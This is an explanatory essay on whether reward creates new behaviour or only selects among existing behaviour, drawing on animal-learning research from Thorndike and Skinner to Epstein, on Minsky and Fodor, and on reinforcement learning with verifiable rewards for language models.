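# Does reward create new behaviour or only select among existing behaviour?

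## What it means to select a behaviour and what it means to create one

Reward, which psychologists also call reinforcement, is an event that follows a behaviour and changes how likely that behaviour is to happen again. The event may be food for a hungry rat, and it is a number for a computer program. Because reward arrives after the behaviour, psychologists have long argued about whether it can give a learner a new behaviour or only make the learner choose better among behaviours that came from somewhere else. Researchers in artificial intelligence have recently taken up the same argument.

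Selection is a change in how often existing behaviours occur, according to their consequences. Suppose a learner can do only three things, and does A 60% of the time, C 30% and B 10%. A trainer rewards B each time it occurs. B might rise to 20% after a few rewards and 90% after a few dozen, while A and C become less frequent. The learner can still do only the same three things, though someone who had watched it for just a minute before training could easily think B was new.

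Now suppose the trainer wants D, which the learner has never done. The trainer waits for D, but the learner does A, then C, then A, A and B. The trainer rewards none of these, so the probabilities stay the same. Doubling the reward for D makes no difference, because the learner never does D and so never receives the reward.

The learner can still come to do D in several ways, and most of the dispute is about how to describe them. It may already produce D once in ten thousand tries, and nobody had watched for long enough to see it. D may just be B followed by C. C may come in slightly different versions, so that the trainer can reward whichever version looks most like D until one of them is D. Or rewarding B may alter something inside the learner and produce D as a by-product. In each case the learner ends up doing D reliably, but whether reward created D is harder to say. Creating a behaviour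 means making the learner able to do something it could not do before, and the cases differ in what the learner could do before.

### Reward in animals

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the classic statement of the basic principle, the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it returns, while those followed by discomfort become less likely. To illustrate why satisfaction must follow closely, Thorndike imagined four boxes that a cat could escape by turning a button, with the door opening one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds later. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last.

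Thorndike held that an animal in difficulty does whatever its inherited and acquired nature has already connected with that sort of difficulty. The response that brings relief is then "selected and connected more firmly". He rejected the popular idea that needing a behaviour helps to bring it about.

Two later terms come from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. An operant is a class of behaviour that has a certain effect on the surroundings and that its consequences can modify. Pressing a lever is one operant, whether the rat uses its left paw, its right paw or its nose. A movement that nobody has seen the rat make can therefore be new as a movement but still belong to an old operant. Shaping means rewarding successively closer approximations to a target. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the trainer first gives food for a slight turn towards the spot, then only for positions nearer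 to it, then only for a forward movement of the head, and finally only for the peck.

The technical vocabulary for this distinction is unsettled. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) reserves "operant conditioning" for learning that adds new behaviours to an animal's repertoire, not for learning that only changes how often, or in what setting, the animal produces existing ones. He notes that other writers use the term for both.

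### The same loop in machines

Reinforcement learning in a machine is a loop. The program receives a description of its situation and draws an action using its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It then receives a reward, and an update changes the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely in similar situations. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the policy's numerical parameters.

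Andrew Barto, who helped to found the modern field, presents reinforcement learning as the law of effect carried into computing in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). He contrasts it with supervised learning, where each training example comes with a label giving the output the program should have produced. A reward only grades the output the program did produce, and the source of the grade need not contain the right answer. Barto therefore calls supervised learning instructional and reinforcement learning selectional, since something has to generate a variety of alternatives before reward can select among them. This variation does not have to be random. Barto allows it to be very sophisticated, provided that nobody fully knows beforehand how a trial will turn out. A sophisticated enough source of variation could therefore be responsible for most of what is credited to reward.

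A language model fits the same scheme. Its situation is the text so far, its policy gives the probability of each possible next piece of text, and the behaviour that earns a reward is usually a whole answer. Developers first pretrain the model to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. Many then train it on worked demonstrations before applying reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, the usual form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on outputs whose correctness a program can check. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way of training reasoning models after pretraining, and notes that some researchers skip the demonstrations and apply it directly to the base model.

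*ReSyn* (2026) describes one round of the procedure. The trainer draws a question and the model generates several answers. A verifier gives each correct answer a 1 and each incorrect answer a 0. The update raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the others. Older methods learned from people's preferences between answers, so the difficulty was estimating what people wanted from noisy judgements. With a verifier, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the difficulty is instead exploration, which means finding rare correct answers among a huge number of possible ones.

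A common version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) compares each answer's reward with the average for its batch. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one answer in eight is correct, the average is 1/8, so the correct answer is 7/8 above average, each wrong one is 1/8 below, and the update can favour the correct answer. If all eight are wrong, every answer is exactly at the average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the theoretical core of the sceptical position is that a model gets no reward signal from a problem if it cannot sample a correct solution.

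Besides single behaviours, a learner might gain a representation or an option. A representation is the set of internal features into which the learner converts its situation before acting. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program, which Barto discusses, extracted certain features from the board position and combined them into a score, rather than judging the board square by square. Such a program can learn to weigh its features better and still miss anything that none of them measures. An option is a course of action with several steps that the learner can choose as a single unit. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1998) gives picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city as examples. The formal definition adds rules for where an option can start and when it stops.

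### Three grades of novelty

"New" can mean at least three things in this dispute, and it helps to keep them apart.

In the weakest sense, a behaviour is new when an old behaviour occurs at a new frequency. A pigeon that pecked a disk a few times an hour now pecks it several times a minute. A base model that solved a certain algebra problem in one out of fifty attempts solves it in forty out of fifty after RLVR. A familiar act in an unfamiliar setting is also new in this sense, because a policy assigns probabilities to actions for each situation.

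The next case is a new arrangement of known parts. For example, a monkey that can push a box and climb on one pushes the box under some hanging fruit and climbs up. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives the example of a language model that can compute two functions, f and g, separately but fails at f(g(x)). If g reverses a word and f drops the first letter, the model can turn "stone" into "enots" and "enots" into "nots", but it fails when asked to do both steps at once. Learning to go from "stone" to "nots" in one answer would be a new arrangement. The component skills, here reversing a word and dropping its first letter, are called primitives.

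In the most demanding sense, creating a behaviour means adding a component that the learner did not have before. For example, a rat learns to tell apart two tones that used to sound the same to it, which it could not have done by recombining its earlier movements. Similarly, a language model that had no way of reversing a word acquires one.

Qu proposes a similar division, based on how readily the base model produces complete correct solutions and how reliably it carries out the primitives when it does not have to combine them. When both measures are high, training only has to amplify existing solutions. Qu calls a task composition-limited when the model carries out the primitives reliably but rarely produces complete solutions, and acquisition-limited when both measures are low. These labels describe what a model lacks before training, but they are not enough to establish what reward can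 then supply.

The boundaries between these grades depend on how finely we describe behaviour. At a fine enough level, everything is an arrangement of existing parts, since any answer is a sequence of tokens the base model can already produce and any movement is a sequence of muscle contractions. But reversing a string and then dropping a letter counts as a single skill, and so as a new part, if we describe it coarsely. To support a claim that reward produced a new skill, researchers therefore need a list of the existing skills made before training.

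The phrase "could not produce before" raises a similar difficulty. The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. A language model gives at least a minute probability to a vast range of strings, including gibberish and correct proofs, so on a strict reading almost nothing it learns to produce counts as a creation. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead consider what a model can practically produce with limited sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. They define elicitation as making behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation as changing the set. This standard seems more useful, but its result depends on how much sampling and search is allowed. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is effectively out of reach for a laboratory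 that samples a thousand times, but not for one that samples ten million times.

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "new" in different senses. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) examines whether reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills or synthesizes novel ones, and its novel skills are combinations of two skills the model has already mastered. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* likewise counts a long chain of reasoning as a new capability when training builds it from sub-tasks the model could already solve. A critic who reserves the word for new parts could accept every measurement in both papers and still maintain that reward had created nothing, but this would be a disagreement about vocabulary until someone specified which sense of "new" was meant.

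### New to the learner and new to the world

A second ambiguity is about whom the behaviour is new to. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The fact that Shakespeare wrote it first doesn't explain how the girl came up with it. Whether reward creates behaviour is likewise a question about the learner. If a model learns to prove a theorem that was far out of its reach before training, it doesn't matter that the proof has been in textbooks for a century.

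Boden counts an idea as new to a person if that person has not had it before, so any idea that is new to the world is also new to the person who has it. For reward to have created a behaviour, the learner must have been unable to produce it beforehand. Almost any long paragraph from a base model is one that nobody has ever written, but the model could produce it all along. So originality alone is weak evidence that training put anything new into the model.

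Boden's three kinds of creativity correspond only partly to the grades. Combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways is a new arrangement. Transforming a style of thought so that previously inconceivable ideas become possible resembles a new part. She places exploration between the two, and compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. It is unclear whether the driver has made a discovery or just chosen an unusual route, and the same uncertainty applies to an answer that a base model had some small chance of giving but never gave.

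### Three views and four questions

On one view, reward only selects, meaning that it changes how often a learner does what it could already do, and any new behaviour comes from instinct, chance, a teacher or pretraining. On a second view, repeated selection creates behaviour, because each round of reward changes the range of behaviour that the next round draws from, and after enough rounds the learner produces behaviours it could not have produced at the start. On a third view, reward creates behaviour by changing what the learner computes, which leads to behaviours that no one ever rewarded.

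These views are closer than they sound. Someone who thinks repeated selection can create behaviour can still agree that any single reward only selects among existing behaviours, and nobody denies that reward changes how often behaviours occur. The views differ on four more specific questions.

One question is whether the successful answers already existed before training. If a base model sometimes gives them, selection is enough to explain the improvement. Another is whether reward can combine known skills into new procedures. A strict selectionist has to say that the combined procedure must first occur by chance, or with help, before reward can reinforce it. A further question is whether reward can produce new representations and options. Evidence that it can would support the third view most, because a feature that the learner did not previously compute is hard to describe as an old alternative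 that became more frequent. The last question is whether reward can shape the source of variation itself. In the opening example, the trainer chose among A, B and C while the range stayed fixed. If reward also changes what the learner is likely to try next, each selection helps produce the alternatives for the next one.

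## The view that reward only selects

The case for this view begins with timing, and in steps it runs as follows:

1. A learner gets a reward for a behaviour only after producing that behaviour.
2. So something other than that reward must have produced the behaviour the first time.
3. All that a reward does is change how often the learner repeats things it has already done.
4. Changing how often a learner repeats things it has already done is selection, and creates nothing.
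5. Therefore reward only selects, and anything new in a learner's behaviour comes from somewhere else.

The two steps about timing are hard to deny. But the claim that reward only changes how often old behaviours recur is about how learners work, and it could turn out to be false. Defenders of the view have mostly argued for the steps about timing.

### Minsky's circularity

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, applied the argument to machines in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which he submitted to a journal in October 1960. He describes a trainer who watches a machine and rewards the responses he likes. The reward "does not initiate behavior, but merely selects", so the machine needs a separate source of varied behaviour, as Barto's later account also requires.

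Minsky illustrates this with a rule. Let p be the probability that an animal turns right at a junction. Each time it turns right and gets a reward, p changes to qp + (1 − q), where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.9, each reward closes a tenth of the gap between p and 1. An animal that turns right once in ten thousand trials would jump to just over 10% after one reward and to about 19% after another. The slow part is the wait for the first right turn, which would take ten thousand trials on average. The formula would raise a probability of zero to 10%, but Minsky allows the trainer to apply it only to behaviour that has just occurred.

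If an animal can only turn left or right, a trainer could make right turns more likely by penalising left turns, even if the animal had never turned right. This works only because whoever wrote the model included "turn right" in the list of possible responses. The penalty shifts probability among the responses on that list but does not explain how they got there.

Minsky returned to the subject in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the section *Learning and Memory*, he calls the idea that people learn to solve hard problems through reward "a deadly circularity", because a person must be able to do something before being rewarded for it. He thinks this was no great problem for Ivan Pavlov, whose animals only had to connect new signals with old behaviours, as when a dog learns to salivate at a sound. It was more of a problem for Skinner, who studied new forms of behaviour. Skinner showed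 that a rewarded operant happens more often, but according to Minsky his work never led to an explanation of how brains produce new operants.

Minsky then makes a weaker complaint, which is easily confused with the circularity. He says that reward and punishment do not explain how people come up with ideas for problems that would otherwise take many lifetimes of trial and error. If trial and error would eventually solve such a problem, then the learner can produce the solution but takes too long to do so. A better source of guesses would fix this, and earlier rewards for partial progress might too. Minsky's own answer is that people learn better ways to learn.

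### The Snarc and the assignment of credit

Minsky had once been so taken with learning by reward that he designed a machine around it, the Snarc, which he describes in *Reinforcement and Reward*, the next section of the book. It had forty simple units, which he called agents, and he connected each one more or less at random to several others that it could arouse. After a success, a reward made each agent more likely to arouse the same agents again. Minsky gave the Snarc problems such as finding a path through a maze while avoiding a predator. It quickly learned to solve easy problems, but never learned hard ones such as building towers or playing chess.

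An agent might suggest a good direction at one point in a complicated maze and a bad direction at another. When the machine eventually succeeded, the reward strengthened both suggestions, and they tended to cancel out. Suppose a learner takes thirty moves to get out of a maze, and ten of them are mistakes. Rewarding only the last five moves teaches only the end of the route, while rewarding all thirty strengthens the mistakes too. Minsky adds that rewarding over such long spans would also erase things the machine had learned earlier.

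Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, which is separate from the circularity. The Snarc made good moves and earned rewards for them, but the rewards went to the wrong places as well as the right ones. By contrast, a machine that never made a good move would learn nothing even with perfect credit assignment.

An even clearer case is a program by R. M. Friedberg, which Minsky discusses in his earlier paper. It wrote other programs, each 64 instructions long, by picking instructions at random. One of its tasks was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Whenever a program worked, its individual instructions became more likely to appear in later attempts. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Random choice alone could produce correct programs, so the slowdown came from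 the reward and not from a lack of variation. Minsky's explanation is that instructions work in groups, so it makes little sense to credit them one at a time. Friedberg's result is a good reason to assign rewards carefully, but it is not evidence that reward can never produce anything new, since a badly assigned reward would fail whichever view were true.

### Pigeons that get food whatever they do

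The best-known experimental support for the selective view comes from pigeons. In 1948 Skinner gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds regardless of what they were doing, and nearly all of them developed an odd ritual. He called this "superstition" and explained it by accidental reward. A bird that happens to be doing something when the food appears repeats the action, which makes the bird more likely to be doing it the next time food appears.

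In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure with six pigeons and observed them much more closely. Four of the birds got two seconds of grain whatever they did, every 12 seconds on one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds on another. The other two birds, and two of the first four, went through a third schedule on which they had to peck a key to get food. Each daily session had 64 feedings, and two of the birds had more than a hundred sessions on a single schedule. Simmelhag pressed buttons to record what each bird was doing, so that she and Staddon could work out how likely each activity was in each second after a feeding.

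The behaviour fell into two kinds. The first kind, which Staddon and Simmelhag call interim activities, occurred soon after eating and included pecking the floor, turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings and sidling along the wall. These activities differed from bird to bird and rarely came just before food. The second kind, which they call the terminal response, began six to eight seconds after the last feeding on the 12-second schedule and usually continued until the next one. In all four birds it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food opening. Making food depend on pecking a key changed the overall pattern very little.

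In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. If Skinner was right, each feeding should have strengthened this habit. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck at all in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. The pecking appeared at almost full strength, and none of the birds later replaced it with another terminal response.

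So pecking, which food had not followed, replaced the behaviour that food had most often followed. Staddon and Simmelhag conclude that pigeons naturally peck in response to food, and that after enough regular feedings they begin to peck when food is due. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the birds pecked the wall, or why one bird kept putting its head in the opening until the researchers changed its feeding schedule.

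They propose dividing the study of learning in two. Principles of variation explain where behaviour comes from before reward acts on it. These include carrying over habits from similar situations, combining several past experiences into something new, exploring, and the typical reactions of a species, such as the tendency of many birds to peck at bright objects. They use "variation" as Darwin did, to mean an organised production of novelty and not mere randomness. Principles of reinforcement explain how the behaviours less closely tied to reward are then eliminated. On this account, variation explains why any behaviour appears, and reward can explain only why other behaviours disappear.

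Staddon and Simmelhag compare explaining behaviour by accidental reward to the reasoning of a breeder who starts with white mice, breeds them for twenty generations without selecting for colour, and then credits "accidental selection" for the mice being white. The comparison fits their experiment, where nothing the birds did affected the food, but it fits ordinary training less well, because there the trainer does select. They accept this, and say that after long shaping the final behaviour depends much less on the particular sources of variation.

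They also admit that their claim that reward only eliminates is closer to a definition than a finding. We observe one behaviour coming to predominate, which would happen whether reward strengthened that behaviour or weakened its rivals. If we decide beforehand to credit every new behaviour to variation, no experiment could show reward creating anything.

The regular food did lead to a new behaviour in these birds, but it did so because predictable food makes pigeons peck, not because it followed a peck. The claim that reward only selects must therefore be about reward as a consequence of behaviour, since food also affects a hungry animal in other ways.

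### Teaching a pigeon to turn in circles

Shaping looks like the obvious counterexample to the view that reward only selects. Within a few minutes, a trainer can get a pigeon to do something it has apparently never done, and Skinner compared the process to a sculptor working a lump of clay. But Robert Epstein, who had worked with Skinner, argues in *Skinner, Creativity, and the Problem of Spontaneous Behavior* (1991) that shaping depends at every step on something that reward does not provide.

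Suppose you want a hungry pigeon to turn in circles. You wait until it turns its head slightly to the right, and you operate the feeder. The pigeon may also have been lifting a wing, taking a step and opening its beak at that moment, in which case you have rewarded those movements too. If it had just pecked the wall, you may have strengthened pecking followed by turning. The pigeon goes on walking and flapping, and before long it turns its head again. This time you wait for a slightly bigger turn. Old movements come back, some of them altered, along with a few you haven't seen before. One of these is a bigger turn, and you reward it. After several minutes, the pigeon is turning in full circles.

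Epstein asks where the larger turns came from. The trainer needed them to continue, but rewarding a small turn did not itself supply a larger one. Skinner tended to answer that variation is random, like mutation. Epstein thinks this answer is far too weak, because the new movements are not random variants of the old one and many are fairly orderly. He points out that Skinner did not write *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* by producing random variations of English.

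Evalyn Segal, following Skinner, had proposed instead that a reward strengthens a whole class of responses, which already includes the new forms. If so, rewarding a small turn also makes larger turns more likely. Epstein objects that nobody can say in advance which movements belong to the class, so one can claim afterwards that it included whatever the pigeon did next. This is a fair criticism of the theory as it stood, but it doesn't show that the underlying idea is wrong. The objection would no longer apply if someone could work out beforehand how the effect of rewarding one movement spreads to others.

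Epstein's own explanation begins with what happens when the trainer withholds food. When a behaviour stops working, animals tend to go back to what worked before, which he calls resurgence. During shaping, the trainer keeps raising the standard, so the current behaviour repeatedly fails to earn food. Older behaviours then return and compete with it, and some blend into more exaggerated forms. He presents this as an approach that might lead to a precise account of shaping. He cites evidence that adult animals learn faster by shaping than young ones, which makes sense if adults have more old behaviours to fall back on. He had also seen old habits mix in this way in pigeons that pushed a box under a toy banana.

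Minsky gives a similar answer in *Resourcefulness* (2005), a draft chapter of a later book. He suggests that after solving a problem, a person stores a kind of switch that can turn the same mental resources on again. An imaginary student asks how only reusing old ways of thinking could lead to anything new. Minsky replies that a new problem is likely to turn on several of these switches at once. The resources then conflict, some shut others down, and those that remain form a combination the person has not used before.

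These explanations make it harder to say that reward contributes nothing to variation. On Epstein's account, the behaviours that return after a failure are ones that earned rewards in the past. A pigeon with a different history of rewards would fall back on different behaviours, and so would produce different variants in the next round of shaping. Reward still doesn't blend the behaviours, but it helps determine which ones are available to blend.

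### Fodor's argument about concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a closely related argument about thought. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he claimed that nobody can learn a new concept. He later presented a revised version of the claim at a symposium whose transcript appears in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005).

Fodor takes learning a concept to mean forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it against experience. To learn the concept of a bachelor, for example, a child might test the hypothesis that a bachelor is an unmarried man. But to consider this hypothesis, the child must already be able to think about unmarried men, and according to Fodor anyone who can do that already has the concept. At most, the child learns a word for it. He concludes that the same applies to any concept, so nobody can learn one they don't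 already have.

Fodor himself points out that this doesn't make all concepts innate. People might acquire them in some way that isn't learning, much as a young bird becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees. He denies that people could acquire them by testing hypotheses. A post on a linguistics blog, *fodor on concepts* (2013), puts the point in terms of a space of hypotheses. A theory of learning specifies where in the space a learner should go, given the evidence, but it assumes that the space already exists.

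The psychologist Susan Carey agrees that this gap exists. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), she complains that models of concept learning do not try to explain where the features they use come from. She also rejects the hope of building every concept from sensations, since nobody can define "cause" or "seven" in terms of how things look or sound. But she thinks children acquire concepts they could not have expressed before. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she argues that infants start with a rich set of concepts, that later systems of concepts differ radically from these, and that a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping helps learners get from one to the other.

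Counting is her best-known example. A child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four" as little more than a string of sounds. Over many months, the child learns what the first few words mean, one at a time, and then notices that each word in the list means one more object than the word before it. The later words, which had been only placeholders, now have meanings, and the child can think about exactly seven things for the first time. A follower of Fodor can reply that the child must already have had the idea of "one more" to notice the pattern. This reply seems strong to me only if having the pieces of an idea is the same as having the idea.

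In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, the philosopher Michael Deigan (2021) finds a different gap in Fodor's argument. Fodor infers that someone who has a thought was already able to have it, which doesn't follow when luck is involved. Someone who reaches into a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and happens to pull out number 58 does not have the ability to pull out number 58. Similarly, a child who modifies theories at random might stumble on one that uses a new concept, find that it fits the evidence, and keep it. Deigan's example is a child who sorts things into magnets and non-magnets, then hits on the idea of things that magnets attract but that don't attract each other. The child becomes able to think with this idea because the theory containing it fit the evidence.

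A random process can build a hypothesis on the spot, just as a person can make up an English sentence without having stored it beforehand. So the new theory need not have been in the child's mind already, like a ball in the bag. Some of the researchers whose model Deigan uses come close to conceding that it must have been, and describe learning as moving probability from one part of a space of hypotheses to another, but Deigan thinks they concede too much.

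Fodor's argument and the argument about reward both rest on the point that a procedure for choosing among alternatives does not explain why there are any alternatives. But the argument about reward is weaker, because Fodor's learner has to think of a concept in order to test it, while a pigeon can turn in a circle without any idea of one. The turn only has to occur, whether because the bird stumbled or because the trainer pushed it.

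Deigan's point about luck also applies to Minsky's sentence about being able to do a thing before getting a reward for it. Minsky's claim is too strong, because a learner only has to do the thing once, perhaps by a fluke. Suppose that Cindy could somehow learn from rewards to find number 58 nine times out of ten. Every reward would have followed a draw that she really made, yet she would gain an ability that she did not have before. A selectionist can rightly say that only the frequency changed, but in this case that change is the difference between luck and skill.

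### What the argument proves

The argument from timing does prove that reward needs some behaviour to act on. Shaping could not teach a pigeon to turn in circles if the pigeon never moved its head. Anyone who claims that reward created a new skill therefore needs to explain how the learner first came to do something worth rewarding.

The stronger claim, that reward never adds anything, also assumes that a reward changes only how often a learner repeats what it has already done. The timing of reward doesn't support this assumption, because a reward comes before all later behaviour and may affect behaviour the learner has never produced. In a neural network, for example, many behaviours depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. Experiments are needed to determine how far these side effects extend.

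Even if each reward only made old behaviour more frequent, it could still affect what behaviour appears next. The reward for a half turn cannot explain the pigeon's first half turn, but the earlier reward for a quarter turn might partly explain it. Epstein could fairly say that something else had to extend the quarter turn into a half turn, but that would have had far fewer chances to happen if the pigeon had rarely made quarter turns.

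## The view that repeated selection creates

If rewarding quarter turns helped produce the pigeon's first half turn, rewarding the half turn can help produce the first full circle. On the second view, a long enough series of such steps creates a behaviour the bird would otherwise never have had.

### Skinner's sculptor

Skinner argued for this view in *Science and Human Behavior* (Skinner, 2014), first published in 1953. He compared the effect of reward on behaviour to a sculptor's work. A finished statue looks entirely new, but Skinner says that "we can always follow the process back to the original undifferentiated lump", in stages as small as we please (*Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 6*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). The sculptor still makes the statue, even though no single stroke does, and Skinner thinks a series of rewards creates new behaviour in the same way.

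He claims that the probability of the final response is very low at first and "in some cases it may even be zero". A trainer who waits for a pigeon to peck a particular spot on the wall may have to wait for hours, days or weeks. By rewarding successive approximations to that peck, the trainer can usually get a hungry bird to peck the spot in two or three minutes.

Skinner admits that pecking is an awkward example for this view. The bird's approach to the spot changes gradually, but the peck itself usually appears ready-made, because the bird either learned it long before the experiment or inherited it. Skinner thinks such ready-made units are rare, at least in vertebrates, and that most behaviour develops from material with no clear divisions. A child learning to stand, walk or talk therefore supports his view better than the pigeon does.

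*Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) compares this account with Darwin's. Natural selection explains species without a creator, and Skinner thought operant conditioning could explain original behaviour without a creative mind. *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior* (Catania, 2003) suggests that he may have first stated the parallel in his 1953 book. By 1981 he was claiming that psychologists had an advantage over biologists, because they could arrange a series of simpler behaviours leading to a complex one and watch the whole process in an afternoon. When biologists find a feature too complex to have arisen in one step, they have to reconstruct the simpler features that led to it, each useful in its own right.

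The parallel also means that Skinner's account needs a supply of variation. He says that a species may stay the same for millions of years because no new variations appear, and that people may keep doing things the same way for the same reason. In his view, evolution had to give animals some behaviour that was not tied to particular triggers, such as the babbling from which children's speech develops. In a later essay, reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52* (2024), he concedes that "selection must wait upon variation" and is therefore usually slow. This limits learning more than evolution, because an animal has to learn within its own lifetime.

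### Forty tries instead of a million

The length of the wait depends on how often rewards come. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence is correct. A learner that guesses whole sequences at random, and gets a reward only when all 20 choices are correct, has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of a reward on each try. It will need 1,048,576 tries on average, which takes about twelve days at one sequence per second.

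Now suppose the learner gets a reward for each correct choice, keeps that choice, and moves on to the next. Each choice takes two tries on average, so all 20 take about 40 tries. The learner is no better at guessing than before, but it no longer has to guess the choices it has already got right.

In an intermediate case, the reward comes after each correct run of five choices, and the learner needs about 32 tries for each run, or 128 in all. If it comes after each run of ten, the total is 2,048. Developers who train language models on easy problems before hard ones are trying to reduce the number of tries in a similar way.

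The calculation assumes that each choice is right or wrong regardless of the other choices, and that the learner keeps every choice it gets right. The first assumption did not hold for Friedberg's program, which gave credit to single instructions that were only useful in groups. Repeated selection doesn't help with a good combination lock either, because having the first three digits right feels exactly like having them all wrong. It can save an enormous amount of time, but only on tasks where a partly correct answer earns some reward.

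In this example the learner could have guessed the full sequence on its first try, though the odds were a million to one. Skinner's claim about a probability of zero needs a different example, such as his description of training a pigeon to hold its head higher. The trainer rewards the bird only when its head is slightly higher than usual, which shifts the whole range of heights upward. Suppose the bird's head always stays within 2 centimetres of its average height, and that average starts at 12 centimetres. At the start, the head never reaches 19 centimetres.

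The trainer rewards head heights more than 1 centimetre above the average, and the average rises to 13.5, the middle of the rewarded heights. The bird now ranges from 11.5 to 15.5 centimetres, so some heights it never reached before have become common. After three more rounds, the average is 18, the range is 16 to 20, and the bird often holds its head at 19 centimetres.

The learner in the opening example had a fixed set of choices, A, B and C, so no amount of reward could produce D. The pigeon's choices, however, depend on what it already does. Reward changes the bird's usual behaviour, and natural variation around that behaviour supplies the next variants.

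A selectionist might reply that the pigeon could reach 19 centimetres all along, since there was a route from its old habits to the new one. But this changes the meaning of "could". It now covers whatever the bird could come to do after some course of training, and on that definition no training could ever create anything. In the ordinary sense, the untrained bird could not do it, or at any rate never would have. (Its neck was always long enough, of course, and Skinner himself says that a higher head is not really a new response.)

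### Who supplied the path?

A more serious objection to the 40 tries is that whoever gives the rewards must know whether each choice is correct, so they must already have the whole sequence. Anyone could read the sequence off a list of the rewarded choices without ever meeting the learner. The trainer seems to have created the sequence and then passed it on very slowly. Richard Dawkins used a similar calculation in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to explain the power of cumulative selection, and he warned that it was misleading in this respect because evolution has no distant target.

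This is a fair description of the 20 choices, but many rewards depend on a result without containing instructions for achieving it. One of Skinner's examples is a child learning to throw. The ball goes furthest if the child lets go when the hand is moving fastest. The distance doesn't specify when to let go, and anyone can see which throw went furthest without knowing the right moment.

He also describes a busy mother who does not answer when her three-year-old calls quietly, but does when the child calls more loudly. Once she gets used to the new volume, she stops answering that too, and the child gets louder still. By answering only the louder calls, she very effectively trains the child to behave in a way she can't stand.

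Changes in the landscape might do the same for a species. In a note to the 1981 paper, Skinner suggests that the slow movement of the continents may have shaped some inherited behaviour too complex to have arisen all at once. If a breeding ground moves away by a few centimetres a year, each generation has to travel only slightly further than the last, but after millions of years the animals are making a very long journey.

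Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, collects cases in which people selected without knowing where it would lead. Darwin thought that whoever first chose a pigeon with a slightly larger tail did not imagine that its descendants would become fantails. A study of 470 violins found that sound-holes changed gradually over several centuries, from the round holes of early fiddles to the f-shaped slits of the great Italian instruments, and that this change made the sound more powerful. Wasserman takes the small steps as a sign of trial and error.

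The gradual change is weak evidence that the makers lacked foresight, since a maker who deliberately tried a slightly longer slit each time would leave the same record. But the answer to the objection allows for deliberate steps. It only requires that nobody had the final shape in mind at the start, and it is hard to believe that a tenth-century fiddle maker did.

The pigeon's trainer has the final behaviour in mind and deserves the credit for the plan. But the pigeon still gains something by learning to turn in circles, just as a student gains something by learning a proof the teacher already knew. The objection does show that an experimenter who rewards well-chosen intermediate steps can't treat the result as the learner's unaided discovery. Epstein's complaint, that rewarding one turn doesn't explain where the next, larger one comes from, applies no matter who planned the steps.

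### Generating and testing inside the head

People often seem to solve problems without repeated selection. Someone who wants to move a sofa through a narrow doorway may look at it for a minute and then get it through on the first try. If nobody has ever rewarded them for moving that sofa, selection by reward seems to have had little to do with their success.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered this sort of objection in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1974). He begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything. One part of the inventor makes up combinations, and the other recognises which are worth having. Valéry thought that genius lay mostly in the choosing.

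Dennett argues that a theory of intelligence must not depend on some part of the mind that is already intelligent, because that part would need explaining too. He thinks the only way to avoid this is to start from one process that produces candidates without understanding and another that tests them, as in natural selection. He concludes that every adaptive improvement must come from some process of generating and testing. This can also happen in imagination, where the person with the sofa can try out several angles and reject the bad ones, using tests that evolution or earlier learning has provided.

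Dennett later arranged this into stages, which Godfrey-Smith sets out. Some creatures adapt only through natural selection. Others can also learn by trying things and keeping what works. Others can run the trials in their heads, so a bad idea does them no harm. Humans can also learn from other people's trials through language.

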